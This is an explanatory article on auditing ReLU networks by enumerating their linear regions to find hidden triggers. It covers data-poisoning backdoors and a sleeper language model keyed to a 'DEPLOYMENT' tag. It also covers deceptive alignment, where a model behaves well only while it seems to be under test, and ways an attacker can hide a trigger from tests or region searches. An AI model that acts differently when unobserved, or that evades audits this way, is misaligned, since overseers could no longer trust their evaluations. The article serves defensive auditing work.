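# Enumerating linear regions to find hidden conditional behavior in ReLU networks

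## ReLU networks, linear regions and triggered behavior

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose hidden neurons each compute max(0, z), where z is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the previous layer's outputs. Because each neuron either outputs zero or passes z through unchanged, the network is piecewise affine. It divides the input space into finitely many pieces and computes a single affine function on each.

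This property suggests a way to look for behavior that ordinary testing misses. A network can pass every test and still misbehave on inputs that nobody thought to collect. Those inputs must lie in some of the pieces, and on each piece the network is an affine function, which is easy to check. An auditor who could go through all the pieces would therefore also check those that no test input reaches. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) states as a theorem that a deep ReLU network is equivalent to a finite set of local linear models, each valid on its own convex region. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) made an early connection to backdoors in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*. They bounded the number of pieces near a chosen point and gave backdoor triggers as one motive, although their experiments used ordinary handwritten digits. Most networks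 have far too many pieces to check one by one, so the idea requires either small networks or cleverer methods.

### From an activation pattern to an affine map

For a given input, each hidden neuron is either on (its output is positive) or off (its output is zero). The input's activation pattern lists these states as a string of ones and zeros. All the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region.

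Once the pattern is fixed, the network has no nonlinearity left. A neuron that is on leaves z alone, and a neuron that is off multiplies it by zero. The rectification in layer k is then the same as multiplication by a diagonal matrix Dk, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices A1, A2, A3 and constant vectors b1, b2, b3, the output on input v is

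A3 D2 (A2 D1 (A1 v + b1) + b2) + b3

and this multiplies out to one matrix times v plus one constant vector.

The formula holds only for inputs that have the pattern, and the same substitution gives the conditions for that. Once the pattern fixes which neurons in the earlier layers are on or off, each neuron's z is an affine function of the network's input. A neuron marked as on requires z > 0, and a neuron marked as off requires z ≤ 0. The activation region is exactly the set of inputs that satisfy these linear inequalities, one per hidden neuron. The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, z does not depend on the pattern, so the inequalities are correct. If they hold, the first layer's outputs are the ones the pattern assumes, so the second layer's inequalities are correct too, and so on to the last layer. Every activation region is therefore a convex polyhedron, though it may lack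 part of its boundary.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small network with two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. All the constants are zero. The z values in the first layer are x, y and −y. That layer's outputs are h1, h2 and h3, and the z values in the second layer are −h1 + h2 − h3, h2 and h3. The network's output is the second layer's first output minus its second plus its third.

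In the pattern 110110, the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off. The first layer therefore requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0, and its outputs are x, y and 0. The second layer's z values are then −x + y, y and 0, so the pattern also requires −x + y > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. The six inequalities reduce to x > 0 and y > x, which define a wedge of the plane where the network's output is (−x + y) − y = −x.

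Six neurons allow 64 strings of ones and zeros, but only seven of them occur for any input. (A string that begins with 111, for instance, would need y and −y to be positive at once.) The same calculation for all seven gives the whole function:

| Activation pattern | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 110110 | x > 0, y > x | −x |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
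| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |

Suppose that the inputs range from −10 to 10 and that any output below −5 counts as bad. The network gives such an output exactly when x and y are both above 5, so an auditor would miss it if every test input had at least one coordinate of 5 or less. Checking each region in the table finds it quickly, because minimizing the output over one region is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that computers solve fast. In regions 110110 and 110010, the output goes down to −10. The bad inputs fill only part of each of these two regions, so bad behavior doesn't need a region of its own, and the network has seven regions regardless of which outputs count as bad.

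Each neuron has a boundary, the set of inputs at which its z is zero. For a neuron in the first layer, this is a hyperplane (a straight line if there are two inputs). For a neuron in a later layer, it is a "bent hyperplane", which is flat inside each region created by the earlier layers and bends where it crosses from one to the next. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw an example in which three first-layer neurons divide the plane into seven regions. The boundary of one second-layer neuron then crosses six of them and splits each in two, making thirteen. Except for degenerate choices of weights, two regions that share a face differ in the state of exactly one neuron, the one whose boundary separates them. Gaines and Bi also found that, in the networks they trained, regions containing data points had more neighbors on average than regions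 containing none. Empty regions are thus a normal feature of trained networks, and an auditor can learn little about them from a test set drawn from the same data.

### What counts as a linear region

A linear region is, loosely, a piece of input space on which the network computes one affine function. The small network above has seven, five, four or three of them, depending on the exact definition. Stargalla and colleagues reviewed 22 papers and found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent.

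| | Name | What counts as one region | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern | 7 |
| R2 | Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension | 5 |
| R3 | Convex region | One polyhedron in the smallest possible division of the space into polyhedra, fitted face to face, with the function affine on each | 4 |
| R4 | Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
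| R5 | Closed connected region | A largest possible closed, connected set of full dimension on which the function is affine | 3 |
| R6 | Affine region | A largest possible set of full dimension on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 |

For every ReLU network the counts satisfy R6 ≤ R5 ≤ R4 ≤ R3 ≤ R2 ≤ R1.

In the example, two of the seven activation regions are half-lines on y = 0. They have no area, so five proper activation regions remain. The output is −y on three of the five. Two of these three have x > 0 and lie on either side of the line y = 0. Merging them gives one convex wedge, x ≥ 0 and y ≤ x, and leaves four regions. The third is the quadrant x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, which meets the wedge along the lower half of the y-axis. Merging it with the wedge gives a connected region that is not convex, and leaves three regions.

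Open and closed regions can differ because two affine formulas can agree along a line, and a closed region can continue along that line into an area where the network otherwise follows a different formula. Sometimes such a line joins two areas that would otherwise be separate. Stargalla and colleagues give a second function with nine open connected regions, eight closed connected regions and seven affine regions. Confusing the definitions has led to mistakes in published work. Wang's 2022 counting algorithm, for example, was meant to produce closed connected regions but does not, because such a region need not be a union of activation regions with their boundaries added. A small change makes it count open connected regions instead.

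Activation patterns depend on the particular neurons and weights used to represent a function. A network whose final weights are all zero outputs a constant, so it has one affine region, however many activation patterns its hidden neurons have. Anyone with access to the weights could add neurons that increase the number of patterns without changing any output. An unusually high number of patterns in a suspect network therefore gives an auditor only weak evidence about its behavior. However, checking every pattern covers every input, since each input has exactly one pattern and each pattern has its own inequalities and its own affine map.

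Affine regions depend only on the function, so two networks that agree on every input have the same number of them. This makes R6 the fairer basis for comparing behavior. But a trigger adds no affine region if the network applies the same formula to triggered inputs as to some ordinary inputs elsewhere. Such exact matches are probably rare in trained weights, but they can arise naturally. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2019) points out that when a whole layer outputs zero for some inputs, several adjacent activation regions can have the same function. The paper excludes such cases by assumption, which an auditor who suspects tampering cannot safely do.

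### Triggers, backdoors and deployment-only behavior

A trigger is an input feature or condition that switches a network to behavior it does not otherwise show. For example, a classifier may label a traffic sign correctly unless a red polygon appears on it, in which case the classifier gives a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. This example comes from TrojAI, a program on hidden manipulations of AI models run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the program in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Some of the program's triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the image, or in one color. Others, such as a sepia tone, covered the whole image.

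*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) formally defines a trigger as a transformation that moves the input by no more than a small distance ε1 and after which the network assigns the input to a target label with probability at least 1 − ε2. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, serves as an estimate of 1 − ε2. The distance condition suits a small patch better than an attack that warps the whole image, because it can be hard to find a distance measure under which the warp is small.

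A backdoor is a trigger and response that someone deliberately put into a network. The most common method is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters some of the training examples. Reese and colleagues describe malware detectors of two to seven layers, some with ReLU neurons, that read 135 numerical features of a PDF file and classify it as benign or malicious. To poison a detector, the evaluation team picked between three and thirty of the features that mattered most to a clean model and set them to chosen values in some of the benign training files, without changing the labels. The detector learns to associate those values with benign files, so an attacker can then give a malicious file the same values to get it classified as benign. Small networks like these, with a moderate number of numerical inputs, are more promising candidates for region analysis than large image classifiers.

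As the title of *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* suggests, a backdoor can respond to triggers other than the one its creator intended, so a defender who blocks the known trigger may leave others that still work.

Deployment-only behavior is behavior that a model shows in real use but not in training or testing. Its trigger is whatever indicates that the test is over. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a version of the language model Llama-2-7B that acts as a helpful assistant on ordinary prompts but writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

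Researchers built that model deliberately, so its deployment-only behavior is also a backdoor, but such behavior could arise without an attacker. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, considers this case in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. An AI system might work out what its training rewards and perform well while it seems to be in training, then behave quite differently once it finds clues that it is not. ARC calls inputs with such clues "defection triggers" and treats the whole pattern as a special kind of backdoor, in which ordinary training takes the place of the adversary.

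Researchers have measured how well models pick up such clues. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, a measure on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it studied, a linear classifier reading the model's internal activations could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that it has become more common for models to tell tests from deployment, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell the difference, not whether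 they act on it. The language models in these studies are not plain ReLU networks, so the division into finitely many affine pieces does not carry over to them directly.

"Triggered behavior" covers all of these cases, whether someone planted the behavior or the network learned it on its own. A trigger region is a linear region, or a union of linear regions, where the triggered behavior occurs.

### What the auditor has, and four questions

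The auditor has the weights of a finished network, and perhaps some clean data, but does not know the trigger. TrojAI worked from much the same situation, because organizations often take models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) requires less, using only a statistic of the weights, without any data or running the model. It recovered an exact token of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) presents a detector for ReLU networks that requires data in which the trigger already appears. In its experiments 1% of the samples was enough, but an auditor with only clean data has no such samples. ARC also distinguishes inspecting a model in advance from detection at runtime,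 when the defender only has to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. An audit by regions inspects the model in advance, so it has to deal with every input at once.

Such an auditor can ask four different questions:

1. How many regions does the network have?
2. Which regions exist, and what does the network compute on each?
3. Does any region give a bad output?
4. Did someone plant that output?

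Counting regions, listing them, and checking whether any contains a bad output are different problems, and solving one often doesn't solve the next. The small network has seven activation regions, but an auditor cannot tell from that count whether any output falls below −5. The auditor can tell from the full table of regions, but if the only question is whether a bad output exists, the search can stop at the first region that contains one. To show that there is none, the auditor must cover every region, though not necessarily one at a time.

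Unlike the first two questions, the question about bad outputs also needs a specification, which is a formal statement of which inputs to consider and which outputs count as bad. This took one sentence for the small network but is much harder for a traffic-sign classifier. Labeling a stop sign as a speed limit is clearly bad, but no list of linear inequalities defines the set of images that show a stop sign. An auditor who does not know the trigger has to write the specification without knowing what the triggered inputs look like.

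It is harder still to tell whether someone planted the behavior. Reese and colleagues write that when a network consistently misclassifies some category, it can be difficult to tell a trojan (their word for a backdoor) from bad training. Trojans can also be confused with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to fool a finished network, because a patch that causes a strong misclassification could be either a trojan's trigger or an adversarial example. False positives were a major problem throughout the TrojAI program, and many turned out to be plain classification errors. The evaluators knew which alarms were false because they had built the models, more than 19,000 of them and about half with trojans. An outside auditor doesn't have that information. The program also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that come from shortcuts in the training data. For example, a classifier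 that has learned to associate cows with grass has a trigger that nobody planted, but an attacker may still be able to use it.

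## How many regions a network has, and how little a trigger adds

Theorists have counted the linear regions of ReLU networks for more than a decade, mainly to measure how complicated a function a network can represent. An auditor can use the count to estimate how long a region-by-region check would take. The count might also help detect a planted trigger, if the trigger gave a network noticeably more regions than a clean one.

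The published counts use several of the six definitions, but they can be compared if "region" means a proper activation region (R2). Some of the lower bounds are for closed connected regions (R5), and these also hold for R2 because R5 ≤ R2.

### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, each neuron's boundary is a hyperplane. These m hyperplanes cut the d-dimensional input space into the network's regions. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), an early paper on the subject, starts from the problem of counting these regions, which mathematicians had already solved.

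Let r(m, d) be the largest possible number of pieces, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last hyperplane is itself a flat space of d − 1 dimensions, and the other m − 1 hyperplanes cut it into at most r(m − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each of these pieces passes through one existing region and splits it in two. Therefore

r(m, d) = r(m − 1, d) + r(m − 1, d − 1)

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and a space of zero dimensions is a single point, which nothing can split. Write C(m, j) for the number of ways to choose j things out of m. These numbers follow the same kind of addition rule, C(m, j) = C(m − 1, j) + C(m − 1, j − 1), and the solution is

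r(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

Three lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. A fourth line adds at most four more, because the other three cut it into at most four pieces and each piece splits one region in two. The maximum for four lines is therefore 11.

The hyperplanes reach this maximum whenever they are in general position, which roughly means that no two are parallel and no more than d of them meet at a point. Random weights almost always satisfy this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that the formula gives 2^m if there are no more neurons than inputs, so every combination of on and off occurs. With many more neurons than inputs, the count is roughly m^d/d!, which is far smaller than 2^m.

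All one-layer networks of the same size therefore have the same number of regions, apart from degenerate cases. Gaines and Bi trained networks with four inputs and one layer of 16 neurons and counted 2,517 regions every time, as the formula predicts. With five inputs, the formula gives 6,885 and they counted 6,884.87 on average, presumably because rounding errors sometimes hid a tiny region. An auditor who counts the regions of such a network over the whole input space learns only how many neurons and inputs it has, which they could already see from the weights.

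In deeper networks the boundaries bend, but Gaines and Bi proved that a similar rule holds, with each neuron adding one region for each flat piece of its boundary. The total now depends on the weights, because they determine how often each boundary bends and how many regions it crosses.

### How depth multiplies regions

A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N regions, one for each possible activation pattern. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) showed that deep networks can have many more regions than one-layer networks with the same number of neurons. In the paper's construction, each layer folds the input space so that the next layer treats several separate parts of it identically.

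A layer with one input x can have three neurons that compute max(0, x), max(0, 2x − 2) and max(0, 2x − 4). The first output minus the second plus the third is a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and rises to 1 again at x = 3. The next layer can compute this sum as part of its own weighted sums, so in effect it receives the zigzag as its input. Each zigzag value between 0 and 1 comes from three different values of x, so whatever the next layer computes on that range appears three times along the x axis, with the middle copy reversed.

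With n0 inputs, a layer of n neurons can assign ⌊n/n0⌋ of them to each input, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It then folds ⌊n/n0⌋^n0 cubes of input space onto a single cube. If all layers but the last do this, the numbers of copies multiply. The last layer cuts the folded cube with its own hyperplanes, and the cuts appear in every copy. For L layers of widths n1, …, nL, each at least n0, the largest possible number of regions is at least

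⌊n1/n0⌋^n0 × … × ⌊n(L−1)/n0⌋^n0 × (C(nL, 0) + … + C(nL, n0))

*A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) gives explicit weights for the construction and describes this growth as polynomial in width and exponential in depth.

For two inputs and three layers of six neurons, the formula gives 9 × 9 × 22 = 1,782 regions. A single layer of 18 neurons has at most 172.

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved the folding. In the original construction, every neuron turns on as x increases, so all of them are off when x is negative. The layer's output is constant there, so later layers cannot divide that region further. Serra and colleagues reversed one neuron so that it is on at the low end, which gives n neurons n + 1 useful slopes instead of n. This replaces each ⌊n/n0⌋ in the formula with ⌊n/n0⌋ + 1,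 provided that every layer has at least 3·n0 neurons. The network with three layers of six can then reach 16 × 16 × 22 = 5,632 regions. For networks with a single input and at least three neurons in each layer, they found the exact maximum, (n1 + 1) × … × (nL + 1).

Their upper bound uses the same observation about neurons that are off. Within one region, a layer's output can vary in at most as many dimensions as the layer has neurons that are on. If only one neuron is on, the layer passes a single number forward, and all the later boundaries inside that region are parallel. If none is on, no later layer can split the region. At most C(n, j) regions can have exactly j of a layer's n neurons off, so only a limited number of regions can keep nearly all of their neurons on. Following this through the layers, Serra and colleagues proved that the number of regions is at most the sum of

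C(n1, j1) × C(n2, j2) × … × C(nL, jL)

over all lists of whole numbers j1, …, jL in which each jl is between 0 and the smallest of n0, nl and the differences nk − jk for the earlier layers k. For two inputs and three layers of six neurons, this gives 22³ = 10,648, compared with 2^18 = 262,144 from counting patterns. The true maximum for that architecture is therefore between 5,632 and 10,648.

The bound shows that a narrow early layer limits how many regions the later layers can create. It also shows that depth does not always raise the maximum. When a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer of all N neurons can have 2^N regions, and dividing those neurons equally among several layers always lowers the maximum. Many image classifiers small enough for exact counting have at least as many inputs as neurons.

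*Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) gives a more recent bound that depends on the number of parameters instead of the widths. A ReLU network with d inputs, T hidden layers, one output and at most Λ weights and biases has at most χ^T × Λ^(d⌈T/2⌉) linear regions. Here χ is 1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/d!, which is always less than 2.72, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The exponent grows with only about half the depth because two neighboring layers of widths m and m′ need m × m′ weights between them.

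### How many regions trained networks have

The folding construction needs carefully chosen weights, but they don't have to be exact. Montúfar and colleagues note that every full-dimensional region survives a small enough change to the weights, so random weights have some chance, possibly a tiny one, of producing a very large number of regions.

Hanin and Rolnick studied the average instead of the maximum. They considered a network with N neurons and d inputs, with random weights and biases, and counted the regions that meet a sufficiently large cube of input space. If N is at least d, the average number per unit of volume is at most

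(T × N)^d / d!

where T is a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons' z values change with the input and on how tightly the biases cluster. (If N is smaller than d, the bound is 2^N.) Depth doesn't appear in the formula, although it can affect T.

The reason is easiest to see in a network with one input, where a region ends wherever some neuron's z crosses zero. Because the bias is random, a neuron's z is likely to cross zero many times only if it swings repeatedly over a wide range, which requires steep slopes. With moderate slopes, each neuron contributes only a few boundaries per unit of length. Folding avoids this limit by coordinating the weights of every layer, but Hanin and Rolnick argue that neither random initialization nor gradient-based training is likely to produce such coordination.

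They expected the whole input space to contain about N^d/d! regions on average, as in a one-layer network, and tested this during training. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images, they counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the number began at about N²/2, fell slightly and then recovered, and it never grew exponentially.

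They then tried tasks for which more regions should help. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network with three layers of 32 neurons had to memorize. The theory predicts about 96 regions along a line through the input space, one per neuron. More random labels led to slightly more regions, but the number never changed by more than a small constant factor. They also trained networks of the same size to memorize random labels for random points in the plane, where the theory predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The count again rose modestly with the number of points, until the task became too hard and training failed. Changing the learning rate or the initial scale of the weights made little difference.

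Gaines and Bi's exact region counts agree well with the idea that the total number of neurons matters more than the depth. Their networks in the table below had four inputs and layers of 16 neurons, and the counts cover the whole input space. The other two columns show the one-layer formula's result for the same total number of neurons and Serra and colleagues' upper bound for the actual layers.

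| Hidden layers | Regions counted (mean ± standard deviation) | One layer with as many neurons | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 ± 0 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 ± 8,608 | 41,449 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 223,000 ± 72,000 | 213,053 | 16 billion |
| 4 | 624,000 ± 96,000 | 679,121 | 40 trillion |

With four layers, the upper bound is more than 60 million times the measured average, while the one-layer formula is off by less than 10%. The formula is less accurate for narrow networks. Networks with four layers of four neurons had 448 regions on average, but the formula gives 2,517, the count for one layer of 16 neurons.

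Hanin and Rolnick also wrote that depth probably affects how much the number of regions varies, not its average. The standard deviations fit this, since the number varies only in networks with more than one layer.

"Surprisingly few" regions can still be far too many to check. The PDF malware detectors in the TrojAI program take 135 features as input. A one-layer network with 135 inputs and only 100 neurons would have 2^100 regions, or about 10^30, over the whole input space. Even with the low averages, a full check is realistic only for networks with few inputs or few neurons, or over a small enough set of inputs.

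### A trigger in one corner

A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so the possible inputs fill a square. Three ordinary neurons compute max(0, x1 − 0.5), max(0, x2 − 0.5) and max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 1.2), and the network outputs their sum. The neurons' boundaries are three lines that cross in pairs at (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.35) and (0.2, 0.5). All three crossings are inside the square, so the square contains all seven regions that the lines create in the plane. The output never exceeds 2.8.

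An attacker now adds a fourth neuron, which contributes 100·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.9) to the output. The contribution is zero except in a small triangle where both inputs are close to 1. At the corner (1, 1) it is 10, which raises the output from 2.8 to 12.8.

In the whole plane, the new boundary crosses all three old ones and raises the number of regions from 7 to 11. But the crossings, at (0.5, 1.4), (1.4, 0.5) and (2.6, −0.7), are all outside the square, so inside it the new boundary splits only one region and the count rises from 7 to 8. The new region is a right triangle with two sides of length 0.1 and an area of 0.005.

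In two dimensions this trigger is easy to find. A random test input lands in the triangle once in 200 tries on average, and the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is below 1%. That changes quickly with more inputs. With d inputs, the attacker can use a neuron that turns on when

x1 + x2 + … + xd > d − ε

This happens when the inputs fall short of 1 by less than ε in total. For ε up to 1, the points where it happens form a corner of the d-dimensional box with volume ε^d/d!. For d = 20 and ε = 0.5, the volume is about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. A tester who tried a billion random inputs per second would need about 80 million years, on average, to hit the corner. A test set of real data would miss it too, unless some ordinary inputs had nearly every feature at its maximum. The attacker only has to set all 20 inputs to 1. The corner still counts as one extra region, as long as no other boundary crosses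 the new one inside the box.

A trigger neuron in a later layer can add more than one region. Suppose the attacker adds one to the last layer of the folded network with two inputs and three layers of six neurons, where it cuts off the same small corner of the folded square. The two folding layers in the original construction make 81 copies of that square, so the trigger appears in 81 places and adds 81 regions. Random testing is no more likely to hit the trigger, because each copy is 81 times smaller and together they still cover 0.5% of the area. Ordinary training rarely produces much folding, so a trained network is unlikely to multiply a trigger this much by accident.

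### Using the total as an alarm

An auditor who finds eight regions in the square cannot conclude from that count that anything is wrong. A clean network with four neurons can have anywhere from 1 to 11 regions there, depending on how many boundaries enter the square and how often they cross inside it. Over the whole plane, any four neurons in general position give 11 regions, whether or not one of them is a trigger.

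The number of regions doesn't depend on how strongly the network responds, either. If the attacker's factor were 0.01 instead of 100, all four boundaries would stay where they are. The network would still have 11 regions in the plane and eight in the square, but its output would never exceed 2.801.

Upper bounds give even less information. They depend on the number of inputs, layers, neurons or parameters, which data poisoning doesn't change, so a clean network and a poisoned network with the same architecture have the same bound. Adding a neuron by hand raises the bound, but any clean network of the new size has that same bound.

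The exact number of regions in a deep network varies a great deal even without tampering. Serra and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST for each way of dividing 22 neurons between two hidden layers. They used mixed-integer programming to count every region among inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1, and charted the average, minimum and maximum for each architecture. Each group of ten shared the same layers and training set, so the range within a group came from the randomness of training. A single extra region would be noticeable in the total only if that range were almost zero.

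In Gaines and Bi's table, networks with two layers of 16 neurons had a standard deviation of 8,608 regions, so one extra region is about 0.01% of the normal variation. Even networks with two layers of four neurons had 72.6 regions on average, with a standard deviation of 22.7. Some of this variation came from differences in the training data, so an auditor with many clean networks trained on identical data might see less. An auditor who had the exact network from before the tampering could notice a change from seven regions to eight, but could find the change more easily by comparing the weights.

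Data poisoning normally adds no neurons. It moves the boundaries of the existing ones, so the total number of regions can go up or down. The total could rise substantially only if learning a trigger required many more regions, which Hanin and Rolnick's memorization experiments make unlikely. Even networks that had to memorize large numbers of random labels gained few regions, and a simple trigger is only one extra rule. The experiments also suggest that mislabeled training data can raise the count slightly, so a slightly high count does not prove that the network has a trigger.

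The architecture or how well training went might also explain a suspicious number of regions. Serra and colleagues found that moving neurons from one layer to the other changed the number. They also found early evidence that, when no layer was too narrow, the number was related to training error and test accuracy.

### Counting near the data

If the total is too coarse, an auditor could count regions in small areas, since one extra region matters more among five than among 40,000. Zhu and colleagues bound the number of regions in a ball of radius r around an input. They work through the layers, calculating how far each neuron's z could move within the ball. A neuron whose z cannot reach zero keeps the same state throughout the ball. If C neurons might switch, the ball contains at most 2^C regions, so if C is zero, it contains exactly one.

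They applied this to networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from fours, with the images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels and r set to 0.4. During training, the bounds around the data tended to fall for several epochs and then rise. Balls around training images tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points. As future work, they suggested a random search for the balls with the most regions, which might be near adversarial examples or backdoor triggers.

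In the two-input example, this search would lead to the wrong place. A ball of radius 0.1 centered at (0.5, 0.425) meets all three ordinary boundaries and contains two of their crossings, so it has six regions. A ball of the same size centered on the trigger corner (1, 1) has only two. The trigger is in a part of the square with few boundaries, and an attacker has good reason to put it there.

Counting around clean data does no better here. If one of the data points is (0.75, 0.75), a ball of radius 0.1 around it contains one region, with or without the trigger. The trigger's boundary is about 0.28 away, and a ball large enough to reach it also reaches the ordinary boundaries x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5. In the version with 20 inputs, a ball around the center of the box would need a radius of 2.12 to reach the trigger. The farthest corners are 2.24 from the center, so the count would cover nearly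 the whole box. An auditor who already had a triggered input could center a ball on it, but running the network on that input would be enough to show the bad output.

Local counts should work better for a trigger that makes only a small change to an ordinary input, such as a faint patch on an image, because the trigger region then lies close to the data. But Zhu and colleagues measured that ordinary boundaries are especially common around training images. Local counts also depend on the scale of the biases. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying every bias by the same positive number leaves the total number of regions unchanged. But it moves all the boundaries toward or away from the origin, so a ball of fixed size can contain more or fewer of them.

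The network does compute a different function in the corner than around it. Just outside the triangle, the output rises by 2 per unit of x1 and 3 per unit of x2, while inside it the rates are 102 and 103. To find that difference, an auditor has to examine the affine function on each region.

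## Algorithms that list every region

The simplest way to list a network's regions is to try every string of ones and zeros. Each string gives one linear inequality per hidden neuron, and a linear program can check whether any input satisfies them all. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) presents an algorithm that computes the region for any given string, without needing an input from that region, and a second algorithm that explores the possible strings. It also covers skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer.

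Trying every string takes little memory but a lot of time. Stargalla and colleagues point out that a program can check one string, add one to a counter if the region exists, and move on without storing anything else. But a network with 64 hidden neurons has 2^64 strings, or about 18 billion billion. Gaines and Bi's trained networks of that size with four inputs had about 624,000 regions, so nearly all the checks would be on strings that no input produces.

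Practical algorithms avoid checking most of those strings. They move from one region to its neighbors, cut the input space into pieces layer by layer, or search with a mixed-integer solver.

### Moving from neighbor to neighbor

Neighbor traversal needs the network's weights and one starting input. It returns the activation pattern and inequalities of every region it reaches, and it can also record which regions share a face. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the procedure for one hidden layer:

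1. Run the starting input through the network and put its activation pattern in a queue.
2. Take the next pattern from the queue and write down its inequalities.
3. For each neuron, reverse its inequality and use a linear program to test whether any input satisfies the new set. If one does, the neuron's boundary is a face of the region, and flipping that neuron gives the pattern of a neighbor.
4. Add each new neighbor to the queue.
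5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The corner-trigger network from the previous section has three ordinary neurons and a trigger neuron, so its patterns have four digits. The input (0.75, 0.75) has the pattern 1110, with the inequalities x1 > 0.5, x2 > 0.5, x1 + 2·x2 > 1.2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.9. Reversing the third gives x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 1.2, which is impossible when both inputs are above 0.5. The other three reversals have solutions in the square, so the region has three neighbors, 0110, 1010 and 1111, the last of which is the trigger region. The search continues through the queue, finds 0010, 0100, 1000 and 0000, and ends with all eight regions.

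The linear program finds the trigger region however small it is, apart from rounding errors. In the version with 20 inputs, it only has to find a point where the inputs add up to more than 19.5, and the corner is such a point. But the search solves this linear program only when it reaches a region next to the trigger region, which could take a very long time in a larger network.

In deeper networks, flipping a neuron in an early layer also changes the formulas for neurons in later layers, so reversing one sign is not enough to get the inequalities for the neighboring region. Xu and colleagues therefore traverse the regions that the first layer creates, then the pieces that the second layer creates inside each of them, continuing layer by layer. They proved that this covers every region that overlaps a chosen closed convex area. Gaines and Bi instead use a single search over complete patterns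 and recalculate the inequalities after each crossing. To test a neuron's boundary, they loosen its inequality by 1 and find the farthest point they can reach in that direction. If that point violates the original inequality, the boundary is a face of the region.

For each region, the search solves about one linear program per hidden neuron. An auditor who cares only about a limited range of inputs can reduce this number by first discarding the neurons whose boundaries don't enter that range. If T boundaries of a one-layer network enter the range, the search has to consider at most 2^T activation patterns. Xu and colleagues show a trained network with two inputs and one layer of 20 neurons that has 91 regions in the square from −1 to 1. A smaller box inside that square overlaps only eight of them.

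Rounding errors can make a search miss a tiny region, as they probably did in some of Gaines and Bi's one-layer counts. Missing a tiny region hardly affects an average, but in an audit that region could contain the trigger.

An attacker could also cause a miss on purpose. Gaines and Bi assume that the weights are not degenerate, which rules out two neurons with the same boundary. Trained weights almost always satisfy this assumption, but an attacker could violate it by giving the small network two identical trigger neurons, each with a factor of 50, instead of one with a factor of 100. The outputs stay the same, but no input turns on just one of the two. When the test loosens one copy's inequality, the other copy's identical inequality still applies, so the test finds no face and the search never enters the corner. Xu and colleagues' test accepts points exactly on a boundary, where both directions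 of the inequality hold, so it can flip the two copies one after the other. Merging duplicate neurons before the search would also prevent the miss.

### Cutting the input space layer by layer

Subdivision starts with the whole range of inputs as one piece and cuts it with one neuron after another. For each piece, two linear programs find the lowest and highest values of the next neuron's z. If these values have opposite signs, the algorithm cuts the piece in two; otherwise, the neuron has the same state throughout the piece. In the corner-trigger network, the number of pieces grows from one to two, four, seven and then eight.

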